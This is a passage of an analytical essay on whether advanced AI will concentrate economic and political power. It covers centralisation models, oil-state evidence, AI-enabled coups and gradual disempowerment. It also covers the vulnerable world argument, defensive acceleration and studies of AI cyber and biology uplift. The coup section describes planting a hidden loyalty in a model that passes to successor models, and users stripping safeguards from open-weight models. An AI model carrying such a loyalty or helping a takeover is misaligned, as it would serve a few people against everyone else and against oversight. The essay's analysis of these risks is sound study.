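The steep fall from 6.2 to 1.24 also depends heavily on the harsh assumption that if headquarters owns a café it cannot handle, the café adds nothing to what its manager gains from dealing with headquarters. A sensible owner would leave such a café to its manager and lose only the benefit of coordination. If owners do this, the threshold for two cafés out of ten is 2.2 instead of 6.2, so more capacity still favours the centre, but by much less.

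### What if the managers can deal with each other?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the managers can never work together without headquarters, and much of their argument depends on this assumption. They prefer a central hub because ten cafés need only ten links to a headquarters but 90 links to each other, counting each direction separately.

In one of the six orders, a manager joins the other manager before headquarters does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count this as working alone, so it contributes α euros in the example. Suppose instead that the managers can make a direct agreement, under which the extra hour is worth 6μ euros. That order then contributes μ, and the threshold for central ownership becomes

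λ > 1 + 2α + μ.

If the managers coordinate as well by themselves as headquarters could coordinate them, μ equals λ and the condition can never hold. Headquarters' own investments would then be the only reason for it to own the cafés. Because the model rules out direct agreements, we cannot use it to work out what happens when AI, or anything else, makes them easy to negotiate. It also leaves out Hayek's solution, which is that people adjust to each other by responding to prices, without a headquarters or 90 separate deals.

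Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several other limits on centralisation. AI learns rare situations badly because it has few examples of them, and people are still better at folding laundry or reading facial expressions. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make its own decisions. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want one from a judge or a therapist even when the law does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these limits to weaken, because their paper is about "transformative" AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. That is a fair reply within their scenario, but it is less helpful for the years before such AI exists. They also accept that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence.

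### What happened to the shops

Their evidence comes mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that sent each shop instructions based on forecasts of customer numbers: when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and in 1991 it began generating each shop's orders automatically. Managers at headquarters decided what each shop would stock and how much.

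Retailing became more concentrated over the same decades. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, according to figures that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) credit in their slides to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses. Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

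Very little of this is evidence about modern AI. Mrs. Fields used an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people, and Walmart's advantage came from satellites and sales records. Most of the rise in retail concentration happened before large language models were available. According to one study that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, most of the national increase since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. When a chain opens in a town that had one independent shop, national concentration rises, but the town's shoppers have more choice.

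Market concentration also differs from central control within a firm, since a company of any size can dictate to its managers or leave them free. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count franchising as a centralised business model, yet a franchisee often owns the outlet, which their own model treats as local ownership. The cases of Mrs. Fields and Walmart are good evidence that easier access to information lets a headquarters take over decisions it once had to leave to shop managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to determine whether AI does the same across the economy, which would require checking whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions to the centre. In one early trial with mixed results, Anthropic let a model make every key decision for a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

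### AI could strengthen the managers instead

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues that the same technology could push decisions outwards. Goldfarb observes that much tacit knowledge already sits at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual sets out many local decisions. If AI makes head office's knowledge transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

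Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their logic can run in this direction, but reply that coordination will still favour the centre where λ is high and α is low. They treat α as fixed, whereas Goldfarb argues that AI will raise it. In the example with ten cafés, all of which headquarters can handle, raising α from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the threshold for λ from 1.24 to 1.73. If λ is 1.5, central ownership meets the threshold before the rise but not afterwards. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI improves the centre's ability to coordinate faster than it improves what people can do without the centre, and neither side has measured this.

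Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that only large organisations had, so that one person could do the work of a department. Online platforms have already given some of these abilities to millions of small sellers, who use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify for payments, logistics and analysis but decide for themselves what to sell. Goldfarb sees this as coordination without central decisions. That is true of decisions about products, but the platforms still set the terms on which sellers trade, as Airbnb does for its hosts.

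Goldfarb's last argument is that AI may spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely. His figures are good evidence that the use of AI is spreading, but not that control of it is, and he accepts that the outcome depends on competition between developers and on whether regulators permit open models. Chatterji and his co-authors say that if competition fails and a few companies supply the AI that all other firms need, those companies can raise its price and take much of the other firms' profit. Even a large number of separately owned firms are less independent than they appear if they all depend on the same supplier.

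Chatterji and colleagues do not predict whether large or small firms will gain more. New companies can design their work around AI from the start, while established ones have to change ways of working designed for people. But established companies often have better access to computing and closer relationships with developers of the leading models.

The two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such a company as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Both can be right, because one person would make decisions that hundreds of employees might once have shared, but ten thousand such companies would spread decisions across the market more widely than ten large ones do.

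### One person with AI against a team of two

The best evidence for Goldfarb's claim about individuals is an experiment that Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The final version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 employees who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each had been produced.

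| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations lifts an average proposal above about 64% of those written by people working alone without AI. The tool also seems to have supplied some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared.

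Pairs kept some advantages. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of those from individuals without AI. Individuals with AI did not do significantly better than individuals without it. Pairs without AI were also the best at picking their own strongest idea, which they did about half the time, compared with 37% for those who used AI. A company that depends on a few outstanding products may therefore still prefer teams.

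Procter & Gamble had given money to the authors' Harvard institute, and several of the authors work for the company, but the judges did not know who had used AI, which is a good safeguard against bias. The larger limitation is that the experiment compared one person with two, rather than with a department or a company, and covered only a single day of work on early product ideas. The employees also still worked within Procter & Gamble, and its managers decided which ideas to take further. The experiment is strong evidence that AI increases "power to", but producing better ideas does not by itself give employees a say over what their company makes.

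GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, so the gains may now be larger, but newer AI may also distribute them differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems to experts. If AI can only advise, it helps the least knowledgeable most, because they can solve harder problems without competing with it. If it can also carry out projects by itself, output is higher but the most knowledgeable gain most, because they can direct many AI agents. The Procter & Gamble tool only advised, and employees who rarely developed products gained a lot from it. AI agents that work by themselves could favour experts and owners instead.

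### From efficient firms to political power

Even if AI makes it efficient for headquarters to own every café, political power won't necessarily become concentrated. A manager who is no longer allowed to choose the pastries can move to another chain, if there is one. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties also jointly choose the owner that gives them the largest total profit to share. A government, however, can take over decisions without anyone's agreement, even when this makes the country poorer. Citizens can also keep power dispersed even when central control would make the country richer.

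Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore offer separate reasons to expect political power to concentrate. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and those that run AI systems can influence what people read. If AI reduces the value of education, people may also invest less in the knowledge that helps them take part in politics. They add that the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account than on centralisation itself. Goldfarb doubts that their model supports conclusions about whole societies. He notes that by the same reasoning his own argument would predict a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism".

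The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI could turn a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage. He describes democracies and dictatorships as different ways of organising information. A dictatorship sends information to one centre, which makes the decisions, while a democracy spreads both information and decisions among many people and institutions. In the twentieth century, no group of officials could process everything a central government needed to know, and Harari thinks this helped democracies to outperform the Soviet Union. AI can process vast amounts of information in one place, and it often improves with more data.

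Harari's argument applies Hayek's and Simon's points to government, and it makes central rule look more workable than it used to. But democracies can use the same AI, so the argument does not show that dictatorships will do better. Frightened officials can still send false reports, however well AI processes them, and a ruler can still refuse to admit a mistake. Harari himself emphasises that democracies have courts, elections and a free press to correct errors, and that a dictator who sees the country only through an AI system could end up controlled by it. Even a ruler who knows everything about the population depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate.

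## What happens when those in power no longer need people's work

Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay orders, and workers can strike. Rulers and owners have therefore had to bargain with large numbers of people, who in many countries used this leverage to win better wages, schools and the vote. If AI systems could fight, administer and produce as well as people, rulers and owners would lose little when people refused to cooperate, so people would have little to bargain with. They might keep their legal rights, but powerful people would lose nothing by ignoring those rights.

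This argument depends on AI being able to replace people in the roles that give them leverage, and on people's rights not lasting long without that leverage. It does not depend on returns to scale, because it could hold even if a hundred companies had equally good AI. It also does not require central decisions to be more efficient.

### What people can bargain with

Suppose a government collects 100 billion euros a year, of which 80 billion depends on people's work. A year-long general strike would cost it 80 billion. If it could break the strike by force for 30 billion, it would rather do that than make concessions worth more than 30 billion. The strikers can therefore win no more than the cost of the strike or the cost of breaking it, whichever is smaller.

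| Situation | Cost of a general strike (billion euros) | Cost of breaking it | Most the strikers can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| AI does most of the work | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| People do most of the work, but AI makes repression cheap | 80 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, people work as much as ever, but cheap surveillance and armed drones leave them with almost nothing to bargain with. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners and feudal lords also depended on other people's labour, but they could usually force people to provide it.

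The example leaves out elections and assumes that the government cares only about its own income. But voters or a sense of duty may protect people who have no economic leverage.

### Coups, drift and the intelligence curse

People who make this argument disagree about who would end up with the power and whether anyone would have to plan it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, focus on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group deliberately seizes power. Plotters normally need many helpers, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot, but plotters who controlled enough AI systems might need almost none.

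In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes several ways to get that control. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him or her personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would pass on to later models it helped build, until governments and armies were using models with that loyalty. A company or country with a large lead in hacking could take over other people's systems. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record comes from a time when plotters needed other people's help. She also points out that a successful coup gives its leaders control of one government, which is far less than power over the world.

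*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. They think the second reason may matter more, though we hardly notice it because we have never seen a society without it. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, because those that hold back lose to rivals that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

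In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems use so much land and energy that people struggle to afford necessities. In either case, power may pass to AI systems rather than to a few human owners. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's notes, distinguishes this shift from concentration, because power could still be spread among many actors, none of them human. Gradual disempowerment is therefore only partly an argument that AI concentrates power.

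In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the incentives of those in power. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its income from oil gains little from good schools, and they expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people in the same way. They suggest testing this by tracking how much government revenue comes from AI companies. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments come to depend on AI companies as heavily as those two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold. The test is useful because a change in revenue should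 be visible before people lose their rights.

None of these arguments depends on AI inevitably concentrating power. Drago and Laine explicitly reject that claim, and the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, presents a similar collapse as a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Carvalho argues that owners and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that if AI ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education.

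### How each loss of power leads to others

Hadshar describes three pathways to concentrated power: seizures of power, growing concentration of wealth, and damage to people's ability to understand events. She worries most about what happens when they combine, and does not expect a coup, or any other single cause, to concentrate power by itself.

Whoever seizes a government can award contracts to allies and control what the public hears. The wealthy can buy political influence and access to the systems a coup would need. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that AI would make it much easier to turn money into power. A billionaire today cannot quickly hire a million people who have the right skills, work well together and will do whatever they are told. With capable AI, the billionaire could instead run more copies of a model, limited mainly by the supply of computing power.

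Confusion makes it easier to concentrate power, because people who cannot tell what is happening cannot organise to stop it. Powerful people may mislead them deliberately, or events may move too fast for voters and journalists to follow. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates using biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts. Voters are getting richer and do not object, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

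The scenario shows how the pathways could fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. The same connections can also work against concentration. A newspaper that exposes a secret loyalty in a military AI model makes a coup harder, and a government that stays accountable can break up a company that has grown too rich. Hadshar notes that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, since they could lose everything to a rival.

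### Does democracy depend on needing workers and soldiers?

Kulveit and his co-authors rely partly on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because the states needed their taxes and military service. Drago and Laine give a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and these chariot fighters dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more evenly.

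Mass armies cannot fully explain why citizens have political rights. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each fielded millions of soldiers without giving them any real say in government. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. That counts against the idea that citizens must be useful as soldiers to keep their rights, although not having an army also makes it harder for a government to repress its citizens.

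Oil allows a better test, because it gives some governments a large income that does not depend on their citizens' work. Political scientists disagree about the results. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries could not create a false pattern. They found no sign that oil and other resources hold back democracy.

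In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. When Andersen and Ross set the threshold for an oil producer at $500 of oil per person a year, the difference was fivefold.

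Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced through better contracts. Lall later corrected for missing data and also found an effect only after the nationalisations. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) raises another possible reason for the timing. Researchers also still disagree about how well the post-1980 result holds up under other statistical choices.

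Countries whose oil is running out also provide evidence. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries where production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Many other countries became more democratic in the same decades, so the change relative to the trend across the sample is a better measure. That change was a gain of about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests became more common and elections more competitive, as one would expect if oil money had been keeping rulers secure. Something else that happened around the same time could explain the change, but Andersen, Hamang and Ross think this unlikely.

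Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes are slower to share power. If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, it also matters who receives the money. Most income from AI now goes to companies, so the comparison with oil states will be closer if governments come to depend on that income.

The comparison is weaker for countries that are already democratic, because most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it has stayed one. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic did not. Still, Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their experience doesn't show how a democracy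 would fare if it needed nobody's work.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth also treat people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. According to research that Drago and Laine discuss, rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. People can therefore have leverage even when rulers don't need their work, if they can threaten revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

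### Are employers already managing without people?

AI can now do a good deal of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

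American office work has also shrunk. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring instead of dismissing people, which is how Drago and Laine had predicted automation would begin. But the report names AI only as a possible cause, and the decline began when AI could do very little office work unaided.

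Workers are also receiving a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, International Business Times reported in December 2026. Kulveit and his co-authors give a labour share of about 60% for most of the past century, but they use a different measure, so the two figures do not show a sudden ten-point fall. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as companies gaining power to raise prices.

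If employers were replacing people on a large scale without losing output, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.1% in a year, near the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on the economy.

Even a steep fall in the labour share would not by itself prove that workers had lost their leverage. Their leverage depends on what would stop if they refused to work, and in 2026 almost everything still would. The people who run a country's power stations, for example, earn a tiny part of its income but could bring the country to a halt. These figures also don't cover soldiers and police, whose refusal matters most in a coup.

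### Using leverage before it is gone

Norway's experience suggests that a country can secure its citizens' position in advance. A government could give every citizen shares in AI companies while it still needs their votes and taxes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives is possible only if people work on it beforehand. Waiting creates a commitment problem, because an owner who no longer needs people has little reason to keep a promise to support them, like the builder who is paid in full before starting the kitchen. Shares are safer than a promise, but a government that no longer needs its citizens could confiscate their shares, so people would also need courts and armed forces that no single leader controls.

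Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to respond differently.

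The criticism is fair, and it makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human power look less likely. But the Luddites did not stop the machines, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, before AI can replace both the strikers and the police.

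Rivalry between owners of AI offers a different kind of protection. If several companies and countries have equally capable systems, each can help stop another from seizing power. This protects well against a coup but poorly against gradual disempowerment, because owners can restrain each other without benefiting anyone else. The barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 limited his power, but most English peasants remained unfree. Carvalho likewise argues that owners could stop depending on workers even if AI companies faced plenty of competition. Competition may even make matters worse, since a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't.

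People may also keep preferring other people as teachers, judges or carers, whatever AI can do. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want a human teacher, but governments will have no incentive to pay for schools. This assumes that governments spend on people only to get a return. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. People can evidently keep getting support from others without being productive, at least while elections work. But pensioners have always lived among workers who shared their interests, and nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone depends on income from machines that a few people own.

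AI could also make its owners so rich that supporting everyone else would cost them almost nothing. That might prevent hunger, but people who live on an owner's generosity have no power over the owner, who can change the terms.

The argument from leverage therefore supports the default claim much better than the inevitability claim. If AI comes to do most work, including that of soldiers and police, and nobody changes who owns it or whom it obeys, ordinary people will probably lose much of their leverage over those in power. Norway is a reason to think good institutions can prevent this, though it has never faced such a severe test. People who want such institutions have a strong reason to demand them early, while striking, withholding taxes and refusing orders still have some effect.

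## Is dispersed power more dangerous?

Some people who dislike concentrated power would still keep the most capable AI in few hands for safety. They argue that if AI lets more people cause a catastrophe, sooner or later one of them will, through malice or by mistake. Rival owners who can restrain each other still can't restrain a lone attacker, who has to succeed only once. Punishment would come too late, so a central authority would have to decide beforehand who may use dangerous abilities.

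Open-weight models make this argument stronger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But physicists learned this only by doing the research. If the easy method had worked, governments could not have kept it secret for long, and people would have destroyed many cities. The argument has four premises:

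1. Technological development continues, and at some point it makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
2. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group that prepares an attack.
3. No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
4. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

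Bostrom concludes that the devastation of civilisation would then be extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Premises 2 to 4 describe today's world fairly well, but nobody knows whether premise 1 is true. Bostrom leaves it open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He considers halting all research unrealistic and ruinous, and he sees little hope of changing everyone's motives. That leaves far more effective policing and global government. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says the hypothesis gives people one reason to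 want such a system, which they must weigh against the danger of tyranny, but he doesn't recommend building it.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each of *N* actors has the same small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

The table uses a yearly chance of one in a million per actor.

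| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of one within a year | Chance of one within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost certain |

Each actor has the same small chance of causing harm in every row. An authority that cut the number of actors from 10 million to 5 million would achieve almost nothing, since the chance of harm within a year would still be 99.3%. To make people safe, it would have to cut access by a factor of thousands.

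Dispersed power can be dangerous even when no one is malicious. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories each discover something too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse".

The calculation assumes that one actor is enough, that every actor is equally dangerous and that nothing stops an attempt. The last assumption matters most for the choice between concentrating AI and dispersing it. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, 100,000 actors would pose the same risk as 1,000 actors facing no defences. A society could therefore lower the risk by improving its defences instead of restricting access.

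### Defences that everyone can use

Buterin calls his version of this idea defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and that do so without giving central authorities more power. He has four fields in mind:

- **Biology:** early detection of outbreaks in wastewater, air filters, cheap tests, and vaccines with open instructions that any modern medical facility could follow.
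- **Physical security:** equipment that keeps working when central supplies fail, such as solar panels and batteries.
- **Computer security:** better-protected devices and accounts, and cryptography that lets people share data without exposing it.
- **Information:** tools for judging claims, such as Community Notes, with which users of a social network add context to misleading posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

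Air filters and masks could stop an outbreak without anyone knowing who started it or having watched that person beforehand. Suppose each person with a new disease would infect three others. If filters prevent half of those infections and masks prevent 40% of the rest, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin and Bostrom reach different conclusions, but both want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. Buterin expects that where defence is hard, people will fight until the strongest one rules. Bostrom warns that putting protection first fails if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology develops. A good defence can also fail if enough people are able to attack. With 10 million actors, a defence that stops 99% of attempts still leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

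Buterin finds one objection most compelling: very capable AI may arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. He suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Owners of equipment that an AI takes over would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to switch off 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only while three international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover all the chips at once, so the bodies could not favour one developer by pausing only its rivals.

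Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, wants less restraint. Under the name "Beff Jezos", he argues for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favours pushing technology forward as fast as possible. He debated Buterin on a podcast that a16z posted on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to the summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin wanted to accelerate more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control over AI. They also discussed whether anyone can steer technological progress at all.

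Putting defence first, as d/acc proposes, requires influence over which technologies arrive first, but so does restricting AI through a central authority. Buterin argues that spreading technology without favouring defence may prevent one particular group from becoming dictators, but leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Someone could also use that risk to pose as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently.

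### Real threats and lost freedoms

Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he warns on the blog Windows on Theory that governments have long used threats to take away people's freedoms. Many Soviet spies did operate in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He wants people to check both how large a risk is and how well a safeguard works.

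His examples are good reasons to distrust emergency powers, but neither spies nor those terrorists could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and restricting them has worked fairly well. Governments have kept bombs away from terrorists mainly by controlling a few rare materials, without watching everyone. So history supports narrow restrictions on dangerous materials much more strongly than it supports broad control over what people may know or do.

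Konwinski objects that secrecy can make AI less safe. Medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants more researchers to be able to do the same with the most advanced AI. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power, models and technical support they need. He accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

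Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", so a commons would not have to publish every model. It might raise the number of organisations with access from ten to a thousand. If each were as risky as the actors in the table, the ten-year risk would rise from 0.01% to 1%. Vetted researchers are probably less dangerous than those actors, though, and might also develop better defences. Konwinski does not say who would decide which organisations to admit.

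### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The *offence-defence balance* compares what attackers and defenders must invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. In computer security, this balance could favour either side. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attacker may need to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. But most attacks take several steps, and defenders can detect an attack at any step. If an attack takes five steps and the defender misses each one 80% of the time, the attacker gets through unnoticed only about a third of the time.

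Tests in 2025 gave defenders some hope. DARPA, an American military research agency, held a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a live contest in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. Neither attack nor defence had a significant advantage when defenders had to keep their systems running.

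In practice, defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI can easily check whether an attack worked, but defenders have no equally clear sign of success. A faulty repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each repair.

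At first, defenders seemed to be coping. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using cheap open models or buying illegally resold access to other models. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

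This is evidence for both sides. More people attacked once capable AI became cheap and easy to get, as supporters of restriction would expect. Ordinary defences still worked where organisations used them, which supports Buterin's view. But many organisations don't use them, and so remain unprotected even though the defences are open to everyone.

The balance could also shift quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder reports that two models then substantially exceeded that trend. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But defenders can use such models too. In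 a two-week trial, AISI used advanced models to find and fix several real faults in its own research platform.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Biology is a harder test for d/acc because pandemic deaths are irreversible, while a hospital can restore its computers from a backup. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people). Both groups worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance.

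Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

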